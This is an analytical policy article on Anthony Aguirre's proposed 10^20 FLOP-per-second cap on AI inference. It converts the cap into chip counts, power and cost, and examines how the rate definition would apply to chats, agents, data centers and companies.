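# How a cap of 10^20 FLOP per second on AI inference compares with real data center capacity

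## What is the 10^20 FLOP per second cap, and where does the figure come from?

The 10^20 FLOP per second cap is a proposed legal limit on how fast an AI system may compute while it runs, equal to a hundred billion billion arithmetic operations per second. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, proposed it in March 2025 in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*. Aguirre argues against building machines that match or surpass top human experts at essentially all intellectual work, and he wants governments to prevent it by imposing two limits on computing. One is this cap, and the other limits the computing used to make a system. An earlier version of the essay, *Close the Gates* (2024), contained both limits, but its cap on operations per second was ten thousand times lower.

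### Amounts, rates and the machines behind them

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that a computer holds to a limited precision. FLOP measure an amount of computing, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast it is done. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s does about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day, and a machine ten times slower does the same amount in ten days. Slow machines can therefore reach any limit on total FLOP if they run long enough, but running longer doesn't bring them closer to a limit on FLOP/s.

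The machines are accelerators, chips built for AI computing, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. People most often express such figures in Nvidia H100s, each rated at just under 10^15 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. The same chip performs more operations per second on shorter numbers. Aguirre proposes 16-bit operations as the standard unit and warns that precision and chip design can change a machine's measured performance by a factor of ten. In 16-bit operations, his cap equals roughly 100,000 H100s.

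A language model is a neural network, a long series of additions and multiplications whose result depends on a large set of stored numbers called parameters, or weights. Training sets these numbers by repeatedly scoring the network's output on a large amount of data and making small changes to the parameters, calculated to improve the score. Inference is the use of the trained model to produce output. The model processes and generates text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Each new token takes about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP, for every parameter used. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token therefore performs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP for each one.

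Training ends, so the computation it uses can be given as a total, which Aguirre puts at 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP for models such as those in the GPT series. Inference continues for as long as anyone uses the model, so its total keeps growing. A limit on how powerfully a system may run has to be set as a rate, in FLOP per second.

### What the proposal contains

Aguirre's thresholds come in pairs, an amount and a rate, with three kinds of legal consequence.

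| Consequence | Total computing | Rate of computing |
|---|---|---|
| Developer must report the model | above 10^25 FLOP | above 10^18 FLOP/s |
| Developer can claim lighter liability | below 10^26 FLOP or less | below 10^19 FLOP/s or less |
| Law forbids the system | above 10^27 FLOP | above 10^20 FLOP/s |

Reporting would begin with quarterly good-faith estimates and become stricter over time, up to cryptographic proof of the FLOP and FLOP/s behind each output. Aguirre very roughly equates the 10^18 FLOP/s threshold with a cluster of 1,000 H100s. In the example implementation in *Keep the Future Human*'s *Appendixes*, chips in a high-speed cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would also need regular permission to keep computing. That permission would come from a remote "governor", an authority that receives data on what the chips are doing.

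The middle row of the table concerns legal liability. For systems that are at once highly capable, general and autonomous, Aguirre wants strict liability, which makes a developer answer for harm even if nobody proves fault. He also wants joint liability across all the companies responsible for the product. A developer could avoid both by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive, demonstrably safe or small. Credible estimates of the system's total training compute and maximum inference rate would be enough to show that it is small. Aguirre does not set a threshold for "small", except that it must be at least ten times below the caps, so the table gives the highest figures that this condition allows.

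The *Appendixes* sort AI systems into five risk tiers, and the highest covers any model that "also exceeds" either cap. Nobody could train or deploy such a model until an international agreement lifted the cap. Because exceeding either cap is enough, a model that took modest computing to train would still be prohibited if someone ran it fast enough. The word "also" makes the tier's scope less clear. The tier just below holds systems strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence together, so a lawyer could read the top tier as covering only those among them that exceed a cap. Aguirre sets no such condition in his main text, where he asks for a hard limit on "the compute rate of AI model outputs", whatever the system can do.

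He defines that rate as the computing that goes into the next output divided by the time between outputs. For one model running steadily, this is about the speed of the cluster it runs on. The main text applies the other cap to all the computing that goes into an output, including both training and running the model, but the appendixes call it a limit for training.

*Keep the Future Human* proposes enforcing the cap mostly through hardware. Manufacturers could give each accelerator a fixed list of other chips with which it may communicate, which would limit the size of any cluster and therefore the speed of any model. The example implementation starts with a US request that companies refrain from training runs above 10^27 FLOP. Registration and hardware rules follow within about a year. The US, China and other countries that host advanced chip manufacturing then make an agreement, with an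 agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency would agree on limits with the member states, lower them if better algorithms made a given amount of computing more dangerous, and raise them if safety could be shown. Because the opening request covers only training, the limit on inference seems to gain legal force later, once the states have agreed on it.

### Why limit the rate as well as the total?

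Aguirre gives a brief rationale for the two caps. He calls total computing a "very imperfect" proxy for what an AI system can do and how dangerous it is, but officials can measure and verify it, so it provides a backstop. This is a reason to cap the total. Capping the rate also requires the premise that running faster makes a system more powerful, which he argues for elsewhere in the essay.

One argument concerns reasoning models, which work through a problem in many passes before they answer. Aguirre points to scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions on which human experts average 70%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, scored 56%, while its reasoning models o1 and o3 scored 78% and 88%. If more computing at inference makes models more capable, developers could get around a limit on training alone. These scores don't isolate the effect of inference, because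 developers also trained the reasoning models further to make good use of the extra passes. But *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, supports the general point. It lists computing at inference among the developments that have weakened the link between the size of a model's main training run and its abilities.

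A system that thinks longer needs more FLOP but not necessarily more FLOP/s, so under a rate cap it could do the same reasoning over a longer time. The cap limits speed, and Aguirre is also concerned about how fast AI runs relative to people. In the 2024 version he wrote that a limit on running speed would keep the most powerful and general parts of an AI system from dramatically outstripping humans, who cannot meaningfully supervise something that works much faster than they do. The 2025 version illustrates this with a chief executive whose entire company operates at a hundred times her own speed. It also includes a table of feedback loops through which AI might improve AI. In one of them, groups of AI systems work out better ways of organizing themselves over hours to weeks, and Aguirre names the inference rate as the limiting factor. If he is right, a cap on the rate would directly limit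 that loop.

A cap on training applies to each network separately, and Aguirre concedes in *Close the Gates* that enough permitted networks, carefully connected, might together amount to the superhuman system he wants to prevent. The 2024 rate limit did not address this, because it too applied to "a given neural network". The 2025 limit applies to an AI system, which he describes as connected neural networks and other software, and this change in scope probably matters as much as the change in the number.

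### The grounds for 10^20

Aguirre partly justifies the training cap of 10^27 FLOP by noting that, in early 2025, it was more than anyone had used to train a model, though he allows that a larger or smaller number might prove right. He gives no reason for 10^20 FLOP/s, which he calls a starting value, "adjustable as appropriate". We can only infer where that figure came from, and the two versions of the essay contain some evidence.

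The 2024 limit was evidently based on human processing speed. Aguirre estimated that a model like GPT-4 needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s to process text as fast as a person does, and he noted that very rough estimates of the human brain's computing capacity fall in the same range. He set his example limit at the top of that range, 10^16 FLOP/s, so a network at the limit would run at about human pace. In 2025 he kept the estimate of human pace but raised the limit by a factor of 10,000, to 10^20 FLOP/s.

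Aguirre's estimate of the computation needed to run a model at human pace is probably too high by a factor of a thousand. It multiplies 560 trillion FLOP per token, a figure for GPT-4 that he took from leaked information, by the roughly seven tokens per second that he thinks human thought requires. At two FLOP per parameter, 560 trillion FLOP would mean that the model used 280 trillion parameters on every token, but the same essay speaks of models with "up to trillions" of parameters in all. A figure of 560 billion FLOP would imply 280 billion parameters, which is far more plausible. Aguirre also cites a lower value, 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, from an Nvidia brochure on Llama 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters. The same arithmetic gives under 6 × 10^12 FLOP/s for that model at seven tokens per second. The brochure's figure may describe the capacity of the hardware that a user ties up, which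 is more than the operations the model performs. If the lower figures are right, 10^16 FLOP/s is far above human pace for a model that simply writes text, and 10^20 is much further above it than the essay suggests.

Reasoning models were only just appearing when Aguirre wrote the 2024 version, which mentions OpenAI's o1-preview in a note. The 2025 version discusses their computing needs. In a note, Aguirre estimates that o3 probably used 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each question of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles that a competent person solves in perhaps 10 to 100 seconds each. To answer in the same time, o3 would have had to run at about 10^20 FLOP/s. The new cap could therefore be read as an update of the old principle, with human speed now calculated for a reasoning model. Aguirre does not make this connection, and the calculation would be weak evidence for it even if he did. His ranges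 allow anything from 10^19 to 10^21 FLOP/s. The note is also attached to a sentence saying that reasoning takes "hundreds or thousands" of times more FLOP/s than plain text, whereas 10^20 is at least ten thousand times his figure for plain text.

A simpler explanation may be that the cap on inference is the speed of a machine that could train the largest permitted model in about four months. A cluster that computes at 10^20 FLOP/s reaches the training cap of 10^27 FLOP in 10^7 seconds, or 116 days. The reporting thresholds, 10^25 FLOP and 10^18 FLOP/s, have the same ratio, and Aguirre notes that a cluster at the rate threshold would take several months to reach the training threshold. The 2024 pair does not fit this pattern, since a machine at 10^16 FLOP/s would have needed more than 300 years to reach the 10^26 FLOP that he then allowed for training. This explanation seems the more likely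 of the two because it accounts for both the current caps and the reporting thresholds, but nothing in the essay settles the matter.

### The same kind of number in other rules

A third possible origin is the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which used 10^20 operations per second as a threshold seventeen months before Aguirre's essay. The threshold applied to the theoretical maximum speed of a computing cluster whose machines were in one place and networked together. Aguirre mentions the order for its other threshold, 10^26 FLOP for training a model, but does not present the order as the source of his cap.

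Despite the shared number, the two rules differ in what they require and what they measure. The order required a company to report any cluster above its threshold to the government but let the company keep using it. The threshold applied to the hardware's maximum capacity, whether or not anyone was using it, while Aguirre's cap applies to the computing behind a particular system's outputs. An owner could have divided a reportable cluster evenly among ten unconnected AI systems and kept each below 10^20 FLOP/s, as long as the cluster's capacity was less than ten times the order's threshold. The reporting requirement ended when President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, before *Keep the Future Human* appeared.

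The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold for total training computation rather than computation per second. As Erben and colleagues explain, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, the same total at which Aguirre would require a report. A model is not prohibited for exceeding this threshold, but its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

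*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets a much lower threshold. It is a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from advanced AI. The treaty defines a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s, which is about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s (15,824 trillion) or 1,280 gigabytes. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their host machines total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if someone has networked them to work on a task together. The treaty would require monitoring of all facilities except those below this size.

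Aguirre's cap is about 6,300 times higher than the MIRI line, but crossing his cap leads to a ban, while crossing the MIRI line leads to monitoring. The MIRI researchers also propose outright bans, including one on further training of an existing model beyond 10^23 FLOP. Running at their full rated speed, 16 H100s would take about 73 days to reach that limit, so a cluster too small to be monitored would need at least that long to break the rule. The MIRI figure is also close to the 10^16 FLOP/s limit that Aguirre used in 2024, so monitoring under the draft treaty would begin at about the speed where his earlier limit would have banned a neural network altogether.

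## How many chips does 10^20 FLOP per second amount to?

In Nvidia H100s, the cap comes to about 101,000 chips or about 50,500, depending on how long the numbers in the calculation are. Nvidia's datasheet lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 3,958 trillion on 8-bit numbers, with an asterisk beside each figure. The asterisk means "with sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a reference page from a university computing service, notes that the values without sparsity are half as high. Ordinary "dense" calculations therefore run at up to 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits, and the division is:

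- 16-bit reading: 10^20 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 H100s
- 8-bit reading: 10^20 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15) ≈ 50,500 H100s

The 16-bit reading follows Aguirre's choice of unit. The 8-bit reading matters because developers now run many models at 8 bits and Epoch AI, a research organization that compiles data on AI computing, counts the world's chips in 8-bit operations. Both readings use rated speed, which real work rarely reaches. For example, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that Nvidia chips running a large language model reach 65% of their rated speed when arithmetic is the bottleneck.

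### Number formats and sparse ratings

A number format sets how many binary digits, or bits, a computer uses to store each number. Sixteen bits can form 65,536 patterns, eight bits 256, and four bits 16, so a computer rounds more coarsely when it uses a shorter format. Nvidia's 4-bit format reduces the rounding error by giving each small group of numbers a shared scaling factor.

Developers accept some rounding in exchange for speed. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), an export policy study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gives two reasons why shorter numbers are more efficient to process. First, the circuits that add and multiply them are simpler, so a designer can fit more circuits into the same area. Second, shorter numbers take up less memory and less of the connection between memory and processor. Only the first of these affects a chip's rated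 speed.

A GPU contains many copies of a processing block called a streaming multiprocessor. Tirumala and Wong (2024), in a presentation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, gave figures for one block. In the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, each block performs 2,048 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle on 16-bit numbers and 4,096 on 8-bit numbers. In Blackwell, the next generation, each block performs 4,096 steps at 16 bits, 8,192 at 8 bits and 16,384 at 4 bits. A chip's rated speed is the number of steps per block times two (each step is a multiplication and an addition), times the number of blocks, times the clock rate. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chip has 160 blocks, so it performs about 1.3 million 16-bit operations per cycle. At roughly 1.9 billion cycles per second, that makes 2,500 trillion operations per second, or 5,000 trillion at 8 bits.

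The newest chips no longer follow this doubling exactly. Blackwell Ultra reaches 15,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits, three times its 8-bit speed. Nvidia rates each GPU in the next generation, Rubin, at 4,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 17,500 trillion at 8 bits and 35,000 trillion at 4 bits. The cap therefore allows more than four times as many Rubin GPUs if it counts 16-bit operations rather than 8-bit ones.

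Sparse ratings are higher still because they count multiplications that the chip skips. If two out of every four neighboring weights in a model are zero, an Nvidia chip can skip those two and finish in half the time. A model whose weights don't have this pattern gains nothing. Other makers offer versions of this feature too, and StorageReview lists Amazon's Trainium2 and Trainium3 among the chips that support it. Dividing the cap by the H100's sparse 8-bit rating gives about 25,300 chips, a quarter of the count from its 16-bit rating without sparsity.

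This is an easy mistake to make with Nvidia's specifications for whole racks. For a rack of 72 GB200s, a version of Blackwell, Nvidia lists 720 quadrillion operations per second at 8 bits, which is a sparse figure. The rack's dense 4-bit speed is also 720 quadrillion. Dividing the cap by 720 quadrillion gives 139 racks, which is right for dense 4-bit work, but dense 8-bit work would need 278.

### The cap in chips and racks

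The table gives the number of chips whose dense rated speeds add up to 10^20 operations per second.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 101,000 | 50,500 | – |
| Nvidia GB200 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 6,700 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 25,000 | 5,700 | 2,900 |
| Google TPU v7 | 44,000 | 22,000 | – |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 152,000 | 76,000 | – |
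| Huawei Ascend 910C | 125,000–128,000 | 63,000–67,000 | – |

The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so its rated speed is the same. The GB300 contains the Blackwell Ultra chip. The other makers' rows are less certain than Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of chip shipments, puts the TPU v7 at about 2.3 times the 8-bit speed of an H100. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) equates one H100 with about 1.5 Trainium2 chips. For both chips, the table assumes that the 16-bit speed is half the 8-bit speed. For the Ascend 910C, the documentation uses 780 to 800 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and assumes about twice that speed at 8 bits, for which no published rating was found.

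Nvidia sells most of its Blackwell chips in racks of 72. At 4 bits, the cap equals 139 racks of GB200s or 93 of GB300s, and at 16 bits it equals 556 racks of either. For Rubin, it ranges from 40 racks at 4 bits to 347 at 16. The chips counted here are GPUs in the usual sense, but announcements about Blackwell may use a different count. A GB200 "superchip" contains two GPUs, and each GPU consists of two pieces of silicon that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has counted as separate GPUs, according to You and colleagues. Ten thousand GB200 GPUs could therefore be announced as 5,000 superchips or as 20,000 GPUs.

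The 4-bit column shows the minimum hardware that could reach the cap, which is probably less than a developer would need in practice. Industry experts told IFP in 2025 that AI companies were not yet using the extra 4-bit speed of Blackwell chips for training. IFP found that companies were beginning to use 4-bit formats for inference, but that many models mix 4-bit numbers with longer ones and so must do part of the work on the slower 8-bit circuits.

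### Aguirre's own conversion

In a footnote to *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or 100 B200s, which are Nvidia Blackwell chips sold outside the GB200 package. That works out to 10^15 FLOP/s per H100, which is the chip's dense 16-bit speed, and 10^16 per B200. Verda, a cloud computing company, lists the B200's dense speeds as 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits, 4.5 × 10^15 at 8 bits and 9 × 10^15 at 4 bits. At those speeds, reaching 10^18 FLOP/s would take about 444 B200s at 16 bits, 222 at 8 bits or 111 at 4 bits.

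Aguirre thus seems to have counted the H100 in 16-bit operations and the B200 in 4-bit ones, though his footnote doesn't name a format. The B200's sparse 8-bit speed would fit equally well, or he may have had in mind Nvidia's claims about how much faster Blackwell runs models in practice. But no single dense format makes a B200 ten times as fast as an H100. The ratio is about 2.3 at both 16 and 8 bits. The cap would therefore be 10,000 B200s if we scale up the footnote's figure, but about 44,000 if we count 16-bit operations.

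### Electric power

A chip's thermal design power is roughly the most electricity it can draw continuously. For the H100 it is 700 watts, so the chips alone would draw about 71 megawatts (MW) under the 16-bit reading and 35 MW under the 8-bit reading. Epoch AI estimates that a whole data center, including servers, networking and cooling, draws roughly twice as much as its chips, so a site at the cap would draw about 140 MW or 70 MW, respectively. IFP's server figures support this estimate. A server with eight H200s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so under the 16-bit reading the servers would draw up to 129 MW, not counting cooling for the building.

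Newer chips draw more power each but do more work per watt. DataCrunch, another cloud provider, lists the GB200 at 1,200 watts per GPU, and SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* lists the GB300 at 1,400. If we again double the chips' power to cover overheads, a site of GB200s at the cap would draw 96 MW at 16 bits, 48 MW at 8 bits and 24 MW at 4 bits. A site of GB300s would draw 112, 56 and 19 MW. The GB300 needs more power than the GB200 for the same work at 16 and 8 bits because Nvidia raised only its 4-bit speed.

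How far a site of Rubin GPUs exceeds the cap depends on the number format. Nvidia's plan for a 100 MW site has 40,000 Rubin GPUs, with a combined rating of 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits, 7 × 10^20 at 8 bits and 1.4 × 10^21 at 4 bits. That is 1.6, 7 or 14 times the cap, so a site exactly at the cap would need about 63, 14 or 7 MW. Nvidia's plan allows 2.5 kilowatts per GPU for everything on the site. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* gives roughly 1.8 kilowatts for the GPU alone, and doubling that to cover the rest of the site would give 3.6. Nvidia may be assuming a more efficient building or chips that run below their maximum power, so power figures based on its plan are best treated as the low end.

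### Purchase cost

In a footnote, Aguirre prices 100 B200s at about $5 million, or $50,000 each. At that price, the 10,000 chips needed to reach the cap would cost $500 million. His price per chip is fairly close to the estimates cited by You et al., which are $2.6 million to $3.5 million for a rack of 72 GB200s, or $36,000 to $49,000 per GPU. At those prices, the 139 racks needed at 4-bit precision would cost about $360 million to $490 million. The number of chips is the weaker part of the estimate, because counting at 16-bit precision requires four times as many.

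| Hardware | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | $2.2–3.0 billion | $1.1–1.5 billion | – |
| GB200 racks | $1.4–1.9 billion | $0.7–1.0 billion | $0.4–0.5 billion |
| GB300 racks | $1.7–2.2 billion | $0.8–1.1 billion | $0.3–0.4 billion |

The H100 row uses $22,000 to $30,000 per chip, the range that You and colleagues assume for 2025. The GB300 row uses $3 million to $4 million per rack, based on an estimate by the bank HSBC and a report of what Apple paid.

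A working data center would cost more than any of these sums. In its model of a Blackwell cluster, IFP assumes that the network between servers costs a little over a quarter as much as the servers, which would raise the 16-bit figure for GB200s to about $1.8–2.5 billion. Land, buildings and power supply would add to that.

Companies that design their own chips pay much less. You and colleagues estimate that Google pays Broadcom, which helps design the TPU and arranges its production, about $12,000 for each TPU v7. At that price, 44,000 would cost about $530 million. They cite a cost to Amazon of about $4,000 per Trainium2 chip, which comes to roughly $600 million for the 152,000 chips that the 16-bit reading requires. Both totals exclude networking. They happen to be close to the $500 million implied by Aguirre's footnote, even though they cover the full 16-bit capacity.

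A developer could also rent the chips. IFP gives a median cloud price of $22.58, evidently per hour, for a server with eight H200s. Under the 16-bit reading, renting enough servers would cost about $285,000 an hour, or $2.5 billion for a year of continuous use, which is about what the chips would cost to buy. The 8-bit reading halves both rental figures.

### The H100-equivalent

Because chips differ so much, Epoch AI converts them all into H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by that of an H100, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million TPU v7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI chose 8-bit formats because it believes that developers widely use them for inference and that the major laboratories also use them for training. It uses the chip's floating-point or integer speed, whichever is higher.

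One H100-equivalent therefore stands for 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and the cap is 50,500 H100-equivalents if it counts 8-bit operations. A data center that Epoch AI lists at 100,000 H100-equivalents would then have a capacity of 2 × 10^20 operations per second, twice the cap. If the law counts 16-bit operations and the site consists of H100s, the site is right at the cap. A reader who remembers the cap as "10^5 H100s" and compares it with Epoch AI's figure would therefore think the site is at the limit even when the law counts 8-bit operations. The opposite error is to multiply 100,000 H100-equivalents by 1,979 trillion and compare the result with a cap in 16-bit operations, which makes the same site look twice as large as it is.

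For most chips the correction is a factor of two, because they run half as fast at 16 bits as at 8 bits. The correction is larger for Rubin. A Rubin GPU counts as 8.8 H100-equivalents based on its 8-bit speed, but at 16 bits it is only about four times as fast as an H100. If the cap applies to 16-bit operations, it therefore allows about 101,000 H100-equivalents of Hopper or Blackwell chips, or about 221,000 of Rubin chips.

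### How a law could define the unit

If a law limited only "16-bit operations", a developer could avoid the limit by running its model entirely at 8 bits. The law therefore also has to say how operations in other formats count toward the limit.

US export controls already include a method for rating chips across number formats. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which decides which chips need an export license, rates them by "total processing performance". IFP explains that this is the chip's dense speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits per operation, using whichever supported format gives the highest result. An H100 scores about 15,800 at both 16 bits (989 × 16) and 8 bits (1,979 × 8). A GB200 scores 40,000 in all three formats.

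Under this method, a 16-bit operation would count as one toward the cap, an 8-bit operation as a half and a 4-bit operation as a quarter. The limit, measured in operations per second times bits, would be 1.6 × 10^21. Reaching it would still take 101,000 H100s or 40,000 GB200s, but the number of GB300s would fall from 40,000 to about 26,700, because their high 4-bit speed gives each one a score of 60,000 (in trillions of operations per second times bits). A Rubin GPU scores 140,000, so 11,400 would be enough.

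IFP prefers to compare chips at 8 bits because total processing performance can mislead when comparing chips of different generations. It treats 4-bit and 8-bit operations as interchangeable, but many models can't make full use of 4-bit arithmetic. This is a strong objection to a rule based on a chip's rating, which would count a GB300's 4-bit speed even when the model running on it can't use that speed. The objection is weaker if the rule counts the operations a system actually performs, as Aguirre's definition suggests.

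Multiplying integers is not a floating-point operation, and a chip can do the two at very different speeds. Lockwood's notes on the GB300 list 5,000 trillion dense operations per second for 8-bit floating-point numbers but only 165 trillion for 8-bit integers. At those speeds, a cap of 10^20 operations per second would equal 20,000 GB300s if it counted 8-bit floating-point operations and about 606,000 if it counted 8-bit integer operations. The 8-bit rating that You and colleagues use for Huawei's Ascend 910B is for integers, so a cap on floating-point operations alone would not count the chip's 8-bit integer work.

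Finally, the limit should use the bit width of the arithmetic, since a model may store its weights in a shorter format. An H200 can store 4-bit weights but has to multiply them as 8-bit numbers. A clause that covered all these cases would multiply each dense operation, integer or floating-point, by the number of bits the chip uses to perform it, and limit an AI system's total to 1.6 × 10^21 per second.

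## Does the cap apply to a conversation, a model, a data center or a company?

Even if a law defines how to count operations, whether a developer exceeds the cap depends on whether the cap applies to each conversation, model, data center or company. Suppose a developer serves 20 million chats at once, with the work split evenly between two models and among four data centers. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and writes 50 tokens per second performs about 10^13 FLOP/s for each chat. The developer's chips then perform 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s in total, which is twice the cap. Each model accounts for 10^20, exactly the cap, and each data center for 5 × 10^19, half the cap. Each chat is ten million times below the cap.

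*Keep the Future Human* doesn't give a single answer. It applies the cap to a system of connected neural networks in one passage and to a single model in others, though the technical definitions in its appendixes come closer to an answer.

### How the essay defines the rate

The definitions start from a single output, such as one token of an answer. Its "compute causal graph" is the set of all digital computations that could have changed the output if their results had been different. The graph includes the computations used to run the model, train it, and prepare its data and inputs. If another AI produced some of that data, the graph also includes the computations behind that AI's output, and so on backward until a person has significantly changed the material. *Keep the Future Human* counts any computation that came before another and could physically have influenced it, unless the developer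 has a clear reason to believe that it had no effect.

"Output Compute" is the total of everything in the graph, in FLOP. The "Inference Compute Rate" is how fast that total grows over a series of outputs:

rate = (Output Compute of the new output − Output Compute of the previous one) ÷ time between them

In a chat, every token depends on the tokens before it, so the graph of a new token contains the graph of the previous token plus the computation for one more token. With the figures above, this adds 2 × 10^11 FLOP 50 times a second, or 10^13 FLOP/s. Training compute is included in both totals, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

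Aguirre's shorter version divides the computing behind the next output by the time between outputs. It gives the same result as the longer version within one chat, but not if the series includes outputs from different users' chats. Two equally long answers to different users have about the same Output Compute, so the longer version, which subtracts one from the other, gives roughly zero. The shorter version gives a very large number because a busy cluster produces tokens so often. Ten million chats at 50 tokens per second yield a token every two nanoseconds. At 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, that is 10^20 FLOP/s, the combined speed of all the chats. The result therefore depends on which outputs belong to one series, which the essay doesn't specify.

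Aguirre approximates the computing speed of a steadily running model as the speed of its whole cluster. This is right if the cluster is working on one problem, but in a commercial service it adds together the computation for separate users' unrelated chats.

### Five cases

The table applies the subtraction formula to five cases, at 10^13 FLOP/s for each chat or agent. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor.

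| Case | What the definition adds up | Rate (FLOP/s) | Compared with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user's chat | The tokens of that chat | 10^13 | Far below |
| A million unrelated chats on the same chips | Each chat separately | 10^13 each | Far below |
| A thousand agents exchanging messages on one task | All thousand agents | 10^16 | Far below |
| A million agents writing to one code base | Every agent whose code could have changed the output | Up to 10^19 on average | A tenth of the cap on average, far above it in bursts |
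| A model that learned from another model's outputs | The new model's own tokens | 10^13 | Far below, unless the developer keeps retraining it |

A single conversation stays far below the cap, even at its peak. If a user pastes in a 100,000-token document and the model processes it in one second, it runs at 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s during that second, which is 1/5,000 of the cap.

The definition and the approximation differ most for unrelated chats. For a million of them on one cluster, the approximation gives at least 10^19 FLOP/s, a million times what the strict definition gives. With ten million chats, the approximation puts the cluster at the cap, although nothing has changed for any user. The chats all depend on the training of the same model, but that doesn't make one chat depend on another.

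Strictly, even these chats may not be independent. Providers process many users' tokens in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which a chip adds numbers. That changes the rounding and occasionally the word the model picks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, discusses ways to control such variation, because an inspector who re-runs a model to check a claimed output needs to get the same result. Since Aguirre wants doubtful cases counted, a regulator who read the cap literally could use this effect to count all the chats on a machine together. He presumably doesn't intend that, and a technical standard could rule it out in a sentence.

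Agents that exchange messages are different, because each one's work can change what the others write. A thousand of them together still use only 1/10,000 of the cap, and reaching it would take ten million. Here the approximation can err in the opposite direction, by undercounting. If the 20 million chats of the opening example were agents working on one task, the definition would put them at twice the cap, but the approximation would give each of the four data centers a separate figure of half the cap.

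When agents share a code base or memory, the connection between them is looser and harder to trace. An agent that fixes one file may depend on a few contributors or on all of them. A programmer who rewrites a file cuts the graph at that point, but merely approving the file apparently isn't enough, because Aguirre's cutoff requires a significant change.

A worse problem is that the formula counts past work as if it were done when its results are read. Suppose an agent works for a year at 10^13 FLOP/s, performing 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP, and saves its results. A second agent first reads them in the fiftieth of a second between two of its tokens. The second agent's Output Compute rises by 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP in that interval, and the formula gives 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP/s, 160 times the cap, even though no chip ran faster. Messages between agents cause smaller jumps of the same kind. A workable law would have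 to count only the operations that chips perform during the interval, or average the rate over a fixed period. Averaging over a day would bring this example below 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, but it would also let a system run at 24 times the cap for one hour if it stood idle for the other 23.

Training one model on another's outputs mostly affects the other cap, which limits total computing. Aguirre gives the example of a distilled model, a smaller model that learns to imitate a larger one, and counts the training of both. If the larger model took 6 × 10^26 FLOP to train and the smaller one 5 × 10^26, the smaller model's total is 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, above the cap of 10^27. Its inference rate is unaffected, because the training is already over and cancels out of the rate calculation.

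That changes if the developer retrains the model while people are using it. An update that takes 10^25 FLOP every day adds an average of 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, which exceeds the cap even without counting any inference. Training on chat transcripts also connects chats that were unrelated when they took place. A service that runs at the cap for a year performs about 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP. If the developer trained a new model on all the replies, that computing would count toward the new model's total, which would then be about three times the cap on the total.

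### Four possible rules

A legislature could apply the cap to each connected system, each model, each site or each company, and existing law offers little guidance on which to choose. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU's AI Act, the revoked US executive order and the UK's non-statutory code, and found that their thresholds for training impose no obligations on inference.

#### Each connected system

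This rule is closest to Aguirre's wording and to his aim of preventing a superhuman system built from many smaller ones. The case for it is that a developer gains capability by concentrating computation on one task, not by answering a million people's separate requests for recipes. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that might perform like one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times as much computing at inference.

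The rule would affect almost no ordinary services, because it would count unrelated chats separately. It might affect little else, since a system doing 10,000 times as much computing per second as one chat would run at 10^17 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the cap. Systems large enough to exceed the cap may gain little from their size, at least with present methods. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* notes that each method of using more inference reaches a plateau, and that a model at GPT-4's level might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase.

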